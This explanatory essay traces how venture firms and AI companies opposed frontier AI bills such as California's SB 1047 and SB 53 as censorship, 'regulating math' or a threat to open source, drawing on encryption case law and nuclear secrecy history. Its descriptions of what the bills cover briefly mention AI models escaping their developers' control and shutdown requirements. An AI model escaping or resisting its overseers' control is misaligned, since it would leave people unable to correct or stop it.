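# Industry campaigns that described frontier AI regulation as censorship and an attack on open source

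## Frontier AI bills and the vocabulary of free speech and open source

Since 2023, venture-capital firms and AI companies in the United States have fought a series of proposals to regulate frontier models, the most capable and most expensive AI models to train at a given time. Opponents have often used language from outside the AI industry, describing the proposals as censorship, a ban on open-source software, an attempt to "regulate math" and a blow to small start-ups. The dispute began over the Biden administration's AI policy and moved to California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It continued over federal policy under President Trump, over transparency laws in California and New York, in the 2026 elections, and over the federal restrictions on particular AI models in June 2026.

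Some of these words have a legal history, mostly from a 1990s fight over encryption software. How well they fit a bill depends on what the bill contains.

### What the bills require

*California SB 53* (2025), which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, is a fairly typical frontier AI bill. Developers who train a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when they release it, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

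Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write and publish a safety plan that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, how they guard the model against theft and how they use outside evaluators. They must then follow the plan, or the state attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. The risks covered are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction or escapes its developer's control. The July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines these risks in nearly the same way.

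SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model with its developer, but other bills limit that discretion or remove it. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), described a federal SAFE AI Act with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier bills that Congress had before it by early December 2026. All three would give the government power to block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system by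 requiring government approval before any release of an advanced model. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The term "frontier AI regulation" covers rules ranging from a duty to publish a document to a duty to obtain permission, so an objection that is strong against a licence may be weak against a reporting rule.

Nearly all of these bills must define which developers they cover, and most do so with a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually 10^26. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but it has practical advantages, several of which appear in SB 53's instructions for updating its definitions. The test should be simple, developers should be able to determine before training whether the law will apply, and outsiders should be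 able to verify the answer. A test of dangerous capability can't be run until the model exists, so it would do poorly at showing developers in advance whether they are covered.

The other purpose is to spare small companies. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, though it conceded that their models might one day need a law too. Many bills therefore add a financial threshold. SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced a compute-based definition of "large" developers with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.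 The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined "large" developers as those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Obernolte's office said the aim was to let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with federal red tape.

### Open weights and open source

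A trained AI model consists largely of weights, numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. After release, the developer cannot recall the weights, monitor how people use them or stop people from training away the model's safeguards.

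People often loosely call such models open source. Strictly, open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Weights alone are not equivalent to source code, because they are the product of training, and someone who wants to understand or rebuild the model also needs the training code and a good account of the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, included all three in its 2024 definition of open-source AI. Meta's Llama models do not meet that definition, because Meta publishes the weights under its own licence, with conditions on use, and does not publish the training data.

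Press coverage has sometimes confused open-weight models with open-source software. An August 2024 CalMatters story published by Local News Matters described Meta as releasing Llama's source code and grouped Llama with tools such as Google's TensorFlow, which is fully open source. The confusion matters in legislation because models loosely called open source also benefit from the goodwill that open-source software has earned over decades. The concern that regulation could hurt open release still has a practical basis. Start-ups do build on free models (users had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times by August 2024), and a law that held developers responsible for whatever strangers did with a published model would most burden the developers who publish. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so open-weight developers must file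 the same reports as other developers, but the law does not forbid them to publish.

### The main opponents

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has been the most persistent source of the arguments examined here. Y Combinator, a start-up incubator that gives young companies money and training in return for shares, circulated a letter against SB 1047 that more than 130 start-up founders signed. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a direct stake as the publisher of Llama. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, publicly opposed the bill.

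OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has both supported and opposed AI regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress in May 2023 to regulate AI, but the company opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's request two years later for binding federal rules on testing protocols, independent assessment and incident reporting. Trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which lobby for many technology companies, also fought the California bill.

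These opponents had different interests. An investor in small companies, a large company that gives its models away, and a laboratory that sells access to closed models can all oppose the same bill for different reasons.

### The encryption cases

Free-speech language entered debates over software regulation through Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley. The United States at the time restricted encryption exports, arguing that they would help foreign governments and criminals hide their communications. When Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need one even for instructions in English. Later Commerce Department rules treated posting code on the internet as an export but exempted the same code in a printed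 book.

Bernstein sued and won in the district court. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The panel held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a government bar on expression before publication. A law requiring newspapers to get an official's approval for each issue would be a clear example. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech.

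The judges began with the nature of source code, which programmers write for other people to read and which a computer cannot run until another program has translated it. Cryptographers use it to state ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations, and the judges had no doubt that requiring a licence to publish equations would raise the same constitutional problem. A licensing scheme can still survive if officials must decide within a short, fixed time, if a court can review a refusal quickly, and if the government bears the burden of going to court to justify the refusal. The export rules set no deadline once an application reached the president, and they ruled out judicial review.

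The panel called its holding narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, in dissent, thought source code was closer to conduct than to speech because most people who want encryption software want to use it rather than read it.

The terms "chilling effect" and "compelled speech", which opponents of AI bills later used, also appear in the opinion. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity for fear of legal consequences. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, stated in the case that he had censored his own publications because he was afraid of breaking the export rules. Compelled speech occurs when the government requires someone to say or disclose something. The panel cited *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on a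 licence plate.

Bernstein's victory did not last as precedent. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the government first added a large exception to its rules and then, in 2002, backed away from them in court, after which the district judge dismissed the suit as not ripe for decision. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) attributed the outcome to a government strategy of softening its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down.

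Junger's own suit, which he brought so he could post encryption programs on his course website, set a firmer precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech if the government shows that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for a fresh look at the amended version. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger called his own case the leading one on programs as protected speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of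 California) (1997)* treats Bernstein's earlier win in the district court as the leading case on encryption.

A case about copying films set the limit a year later. Film studios had obtained an order against a website that posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the order. The court accepted that code is speech, but it likened DeCSS to a skeleton key and rejected the defendants' comparison with blueprints and recipes. Those do nothing until a person has read, understood and acted on them, while a program can do its work at the click of a mouse. The court therefore treated code as having a speech part and a functional part. A rule aimed only at the function faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve a substantial government interest unrelated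 to suppressing expression and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

The decisions support a narrower claim than "code is speech". Source code has constitutional protection, and a law requiring a discretionary licence to publish it is highly vulnerable to constitutional challenge, but a law directed at what a program does can be upheld. None of the three courts considered model weights, which no person writes and nobody reads the way people read source code.

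The terms also apply to different parts of an AI bill. A requirement to obtain a licence before release, as in the MONITOR Act, most resembles the scheme that Bernstein fought. A duty to publish a safety plan could be challenged as compelled speech, though governments already require companies to disclose many facts, from food ingredients to financial losses. Liability for later misuse might have a chilling effect.

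Civil-liberties groups also make the free-speech argument. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, applied the same principle to federal export controls on AI models, though it said the dangers of advanced AI might justify limited regulation.

### Three different claims

The campaigns against frontier AI bills made claims that are easy to confuse. The free-speech claim is that the state may not forbid people to publish a model or force them to make statements about it. This is a question of constitutional law, and the answer depends little on the size of the company. The open-source claim is a prediction that developers will stop releasing models freely if the law makes release illegal or too risky. Testing it requires reading the duties and liabilities in the bill and working out what an open-weight developer could still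 do.

The small-business claim is that start-ups cannot afford compliance. It is often paired with a charge of regulatory capture, meaning that the rules will end up serving the large companies they are meant to restrain. "Little Tech", a16z's name for start-ups as opposed to large established companies, belongs to this argument about cost and competition rather than to the vocabulary of civil liberties.

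Campaigns often combined the free-speech and open-source claims in a single sentence. In an open letter that Goldman quoted, a16z said SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small-business entrepreneurship. In First Amendment law, a "chilling effect" is the deterrence of expression, but a16z applied the term to business activity.

The claims about small business and open source are connected. Supporters of SB 1047 said that the vast majority of start-ups would fall below its thresholds. Opponents answered, as Local News Matters reported, that start-ups would still suffer because they depend on free models from companies above the thresholds. That argument is coherent, but it depends wholly on the prediction that the bill would lead those companies to stop releasing models openly. If Meta would have gone on publishing Llama under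 the bill, this part of the small-business case fails. The free-speech claim does not depend on either of the others. A licensing law that exempted every start-up in California could still be an unconstitutional prior restraint on OpenAI, and a payroll tax can ruin a start-up without raising a free-speech issue.

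## "Regulating math": the argument against federal AI controls, 2023–2024

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, their protections for the weights and the model's safety test results. The order did not ban any model or require a licence. It gave the Commerce Department until July 2024 to consult experts and recommend a policy on open-weight models. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, called the order good news on paper, with much depending on the details.

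### The November 2023 letter

Andreessen Horowitz responded within days with an open letter to Biden. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed it along with LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and others. McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he also signed, wrote in *Open Source AI* that the signatories thought the order's definitions were so broad that they could stifle AI development. They also argued that open-source AI was more secure than closed AI because outsiders could find and fix its flaws.

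That security argument comes from ordinary software. People can read source code, so a mistake is more likely to be found when more people read it. Reading a model's weights does not show what the model will do, which is why researchers often call AI models black boxes. The signatories addressed this problem in one sentence, writing that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The sentence appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a web page by advocates of much stricter limits on AI. Andreessen Horowitz also made the claim to the UK Parliament. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated it to a US Senate forum in December 2023 (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

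The claim was false. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this. Casado acknowledged the error when pressed. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reported in 2024 that Casado still had the claim pinned on Twitter several months after retracting it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. The problem remained unsolved in 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*.

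Part of the case for openness still holds after the retraction. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model, alter it and examine its internal activity in ways that the owner of a closed model may not allow. In the Commerce Department's consultation, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) pointed to a letter from civil-society groups and academics about the benefits at stake and the safety problems that might go unaddressed. But outside researchers only partly understand the systems they experiment on, and they cannot check them line by line, as the comparison with source code implies they can.

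McNamara summarized the letter's case as based on openness and security. Andreessen made the argument about mathematics in his own posts. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) quotes a 2023 post in which Andreessen called the regulation of "AI (math)" the foundation of a new totalitarianism. In a March 2024 post, he wrote that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips".

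### The disputed White House meeting

Andreessen and Horowitz say that a White House official told them the government was prepared to restrict mathematics. Andreessen says they met senior staff in Washington in May 2024. They described the conversation in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a 16 July podcast in which they also endorsed Trump.

Andreessen and Horowitz had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, could mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics. According to Andreessen, who called his account verbatim, the officials replied that whole areas of physics had been classified in the nuclear era, that this research had vanished, and that the government would now classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction" (Hetzner, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*). Andreessen said he could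 not tolerate the idea of linear algebra, the mathematics of number arrays that AI models depend on, becoming a state secret.

Andreessen told the story again in January 2025, in a *New York Times* interview excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. In this version, the founders asked how anyone could ban open-source AI when it was "just math and code on the internet", and the officials replied that the government had classified areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for mathematics or AI if it needed to.

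Horowitz gave his fullest account in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (The Innermost Loop, February 2026). He recalled telling the official that AI is math at its core, so restricting models means either outlawing parts of math or limiting how much of it people can do. "Yes, we can do that," the official replied, adding that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still classified.

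In all three accounts, the founders bring up mathematics and an official answers with nuclear physics, but the accounts differ on how serious the threat was. It was close to a plan in the July 2024 account and conditional in the January 2025 one, while in Horowitz's version the official claimed only that the government was able to do it. People often remember a startling conversation differently, and what the accounts share makes it fairly likely that someone did mention nuclear secrecy. But they don't show whether the official meant that the government had this power or that it would use it, which is a much stronger claim.

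None of these accounts names the official. Techdirt's hostile article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a passage of the July podcast in which Horowitz listed some of the people they had met: Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

Andreessen also alleged that officials wanted the AI industry to consist of two or three large companies under direct government control, with no start-ups. He repeated this in December 2024 on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. When Weiss later asked Sam Altman about the allegation, he said he didn't think it was true and didn't know what Andreessen was referring to, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies, but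 there was "never anything like that", and he doubted the administration was competent enough to carry it out.

Altman had access to the relevant officials. The White House (2023) lists him among the participants in a meeting with AI executives on 4 May 2023, along with Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo. However, he was describing his own meetings, and OpenAI would have been one of the likeliest to benefit from the arrangement Andreessen described. He was also answering a question about competition, so his denial doesn't directly address the alleged remark about classifying mathematics.

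In a March 2025 interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein (2025) raised Andreessen's criticism with Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI. Klein asked what the policy debate was really about, given that the administration had done so little to hold the technology back. Buchanan answered that officials should understand a technology before acting on it, and defended export controls on chips and the creation of an AI Safety Institute. He did not confirm or deny the exchange about physics.

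Sullivan's public remarks are also hard to reconcile with a settled plan for secrecy. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he discussed how AI differed from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons. In January 2025 he told reporters that AI, unlike atomic weapons, was developing outside government and its system of security clearances, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He presented this as a cause for concern, so he may well have found the nuclear precedent attractive, but he was describing an industry that the government had left in private hands.

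The administration's own publications are the best evidence of its intentions. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, the Commerce Department delivered the report that Biden's order had requested. PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024) reported that the department found no need at that time to restrict the release of open-weight models. This finding left room for later restrictions, so it is compatible with a conditional threat, but not with a decision already made to end open-source AI.

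In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's December 2024 account of the meeting, and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. The post contained no new evidence about the meeting, but MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that it had received nearly 60 million views.

### From arithmetic to a limit on government

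Casado made the argument in more measured terms in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (December 2024). He listed "attempting to regulate math" alongside adding backdoors to phones or cryptography as policies that had failed every time. A backdoor is a hidden means of access, which some governments have wanted so that police can read encrypted messages. Casado said such approaches would also fail with AI unless research showed that AI posed a substantial new risk compared with existing computer systems.

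The comparison with backdoors fits some proposals better than others. A backdoor weakens a product for everyone, because criminals can find the same opening that police use. Requiring developers to keep control of every copy of a model would similarly change what they could release, in effect prohibiting open weights. But requiring them to test a model and report the results would not change the product.

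The general argument is that an AI model is arithmetic, so a limit on models is a limit on arithmetic. On this view, such limits are either futile, because nobody can enforce them, or illegitimate, because no free government should try. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, expressed the futility claim in the slogan "Politicians can't change math" during the later dispute over SB 1047.

An AI model is arithmetic, as is every other computer program. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for each possible next word. Training uses the same kind of arithmetic to adjust the weights until the predictions improve. Volkswagen's emissions software was also arithmetic, but that did not protect the company from penalties. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars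 to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running, and it paid billions of dollars after American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. Hays reported that Amodei made the point more broadly, saying that the brain also sums up calculations and so "the whole universe is math".

Casado has a better reason for treating AI like other software. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a podcast interview, he said he expected AI to keep progressing steadily as a useful tool, with no step change in the nature of computers or software. Existing law may be enough if he is right, but being made of arithmetic will not make models any safer if he is wrong.

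The claim that limiting models limits arithmetic depends on an ambiguity in the word "math," which can mean knowledge (such as the methods in a textbook), the act of calculating, or the file of numbers that training produces. Horowitz's statement to the official covered the first two, since he objected both to outlawing parts of math and to limiting how much of it people can do. Biden's order banned no methods and set no limit on computation. Its threshold of 10^26 operations only triggered a reporting requirement.

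Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations takes a large data centre, which a company has to buy or rent. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so one chip running constantly at that speed would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. A company with 20,000 such chips would need 58 days at full speed, or about five months at a more realistic 40 percent. A threshold this high does not affect people studying linear algebra, and governments routinely regulate industrial projects of this size. A duty on companies that spend $100 million on training would likewise leave everyone else free to study, teach and publish the mathematics.

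The argument that controls would be futile is stronger for published work. Thousands of people know how to train language models, the main methods are in open papers, and a government can't recall a paper or a downloaded file of weights. Even when mathematics is kept secret, others may soon discover it independently. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, which the agency kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method and made it public in 1977.

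Opponents also have a good point that the operation count is a poor proxy for danger. Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Horowitz complained on the July 2024 podcast, in the passage Techdirt quoted, that White House officials seemed never to have heard of distillation when they assumed that only a few companies could field big models. Biden partly conceded the problem in his order by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers can still calculate the operation count before training, so the objection, which doesn't depend on calling AI math, is a good reason to revise thresholds often and add other tests.

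### What nuclear secrecy did to physics

People were publicly debating the nuclear comparison before the founders' meeting. In March 2024 Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, asked Andreessen whether he would open source the Manhattan Project, a question Confino put in the headline of *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz's partners have since rejected the comparison. Open source was "wrongly equated to nuclear risk", according to the description of the podcast *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025).

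The official whom the founders described was right that the United States has put privately conceived scientific ideas under secrecy rules. American physicists began voluntarily withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and the Manhattan Project made secrecy compulsory for its workers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use in generating power. Information could fall into the category as soon as somebody thought of it, even if that person had no government funding or access to secret documents. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

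Andreessen's version of the reply, in which the classified research "vanished", greatly exaggerates the effect on physics. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the science behind the bomb, and in the 1950s it declassified much of its reactor research. Weapons design stayed secret, but university physicists kept publishing about atomic nuclei and particles. Horowitz told The Innermost Loop that physics had made startlingly little progress since Einstein and John von Neumann, and wondered whether secrecy had hidden some idea that would have helped, though he said he did not know what was still classified. Physicists developed the Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles, in open journals during the 1960s and 1970s, after both men had died.

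A president could not simply apply the same policy to AI, because the ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear secrecy rules cover private ideas because Congress passed a statute that does so, and classifying a private company's training methods would require a similar one. The government already has a narrower power in export controls, which the Commerce Department used against particular AI models in June 2026.

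Horowitz argues that nuclear secrecy achieved nothing because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway, down to the trigger mechanism. Spies did pass the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, which is a fair warning that governments may not be able to keep a valuable design secret for long. But countries have had more success controlling materials than ideas. The basic principles of a fission bomb have been public for decades, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and inspectors watch the places that make them.

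Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A frontier training run needs many thousands of them, and a government can restrict their sale without restricting anyone's research. Casado wrote that export limits on chips had brought the United States "limited but likely positive outcomes", in the same essay where he dismissed regulating math. That concession undercuts Andreessen's post of March 2024, which listed chips alongside math and software. The parallel no longer holds once a developer releases weights, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Nuclear history therefore gives some support to controls on chips and training, but very little to the idea that a government could take back a published model.

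Secrecy rules can also conflict with the First Amendment. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the act's born-secret rule was constitutional.

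### Whether model weights are speech

The encryption cases left open whether a ban on publishing model weights would violate the First Amendment. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but weights mainly make a computer do something, and people rarely, if ever, communicate by reading them. On this view, a rule could still be unconstitutional if, for instance, officials banned a model because they disliked the political opinions in its answers.

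The argument for First Amendment protection usually starts with model output. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment generally protects this output, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in creating their own speech. Defenders of open weights can extend this argument to the models themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, even though paper and ink are not themselves speech. If the state can't single out materials used for publishing, it may not be free to single out a tool that millions of people use to write.

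Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces a text, no person has chosen to communicate its content, so a safety rule about that text does not censor a speaker. Courts have not settled the question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

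Rozenshtein has the better reading of the encryption cases. The argument from users' rights is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the weights. Even if it succeeded, a court could follow the decision on DVD-copying software and apply only intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at what a model does. A ban on releasing a model that gave real help with a biological weapon would have a fair chance of surviving that test, but a ban on publishing a paper about how to train such a model would be much harder to defend, because the paper is speech under any theory. Biden's order didn't restrict either kind of publication. It raised the narrower constitutional question of compelled speech, because it required companies to give information to the government.

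## "Little Tech" and the campaign against California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 drew a much larger campaign than Biden's order, which mostly asked companies for information. The bill would have made them take precautions and answer to the state for failures. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly, so the accuracy of a claim about it depends partly on when it was made.

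### What the bill required in June 2024

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing on 18 June, including amendments that were added to the printed text two days later. The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The most advanced models of the time had used about 10^25 operations, so the bill covered no model then on the market.

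SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

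SB 1047 would have required the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. The certificate would have had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's precautions would fail.

The bill would have let the state attorney general sue over violations. If harm had occurred or public safety was in imminent danger, a court could award damages or order the developer to shut the model down or delete its weights. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates, accredited auditors and charged developers fees. From 2027 it could change the compute thresholds, but only the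 legislature could change the $100 million figure.

The committee wrote that these requirements did not amount to a state licensing regime. The June text did not require an official to approve a model, but from 2028 it would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before release. This was the closest it came to prior approval, though the campaign's best-known claims were about other provisions.

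### How the campaign worked

Andreessen Horowitz made its case to the public in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Anjney Midha, published on 19 June (Midha, 2024). Midha told readers to read the bill, call their Assembly member to ask for a no vote, and post on sites such as Twitter, where legislators would see their posts. He said the bill had blindsided founders and investors. Wiener answered that he had published a detailed outline in September 2023 and had asked Y Combinator for comments that year.

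Y Combinator joined the campaign two days after the interview. According to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), more than 140 founders of AI start-ups signed its letter. Luther Lowe, the incubator's head of public policy, said the letter had come together in less than 48 hours and represented "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". Chamber of Progress had started an online petition earlier that week. When Wiener wrote to the two investment firms on 1 July to complain, he listed letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website among their statements on the bill.

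Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied privately. It hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill. Kinney's firm once said on its website that he had advised Newsom for "nearly 14 years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020). Newsom had drawn national criticism for attending Kinney's fiftieth birthday dinner at the French Laundry during the pandemic. The hire shows that the firm wanted access to the governor, but not what Kinney told him or whether it affected his decision on the bill.

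The amount opponents spent fighting SB 1047 is harder to determine, because the reported lobbying totals also cover other bills. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, according to Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that sum covered dozens of other policies. Google then reported spending $10.7 million from July to September, its highest quarterly total in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). In the same months, it was fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay news outlets. LAist reported that Google's filing lists more than 30 bills and does not divide the money among them. CalMatters (2024) found that all interests together spent nearly $168 million lobbying California that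 quarter, a record.

Andreessen Horowitz was the most visible opponent of SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, called the firm's campaign especially confrontational and dishonest, but judged that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most politically influential. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote for a coalition of trade associations, and the committee's list of opponents included TechNet and the Flasher Barricade Association. In June the committee listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation as a supporter of the bill if it was amended.

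### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made the small-business argument in general terms in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July, two weeks after Lowe had used the phrase "Little Tech" against SB 1047. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and promised to support politicians of either party who favoured start-ups and oppose those who did not.

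The founders argued that a start-up that grows dominant tries to keep its position by persuading the government to adopt rules that it can afford to follow and new competitors can't, a form of regulatory capture. They said this leads to monopoly, slow productivity growth and high prices, and had already done so in health care, education and housing. They added that big companies were well represented in Washington and start-ups were not, so their firm would defend "the freedom to research, to invent, to create jobs, to build the future".

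That phrase is the closest the agenda comes to the language of civil liberties. Its one complaint about AI regulation is that agencies were getting permission to treat AI as they had treated blockchain, with investigations, prosecutions and threats. It does not name any AI bill or mention California, open source or free speech. Its other complaints include a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains and regulators who stop large companies from buying start-ups. Both matter a great deal to venture capitalists, who often make their money when a start-up is sold. But a start-up that Google buys does not compete with Google, so on acquisitions, investors' interests differ from the aim of challenging incumbents.

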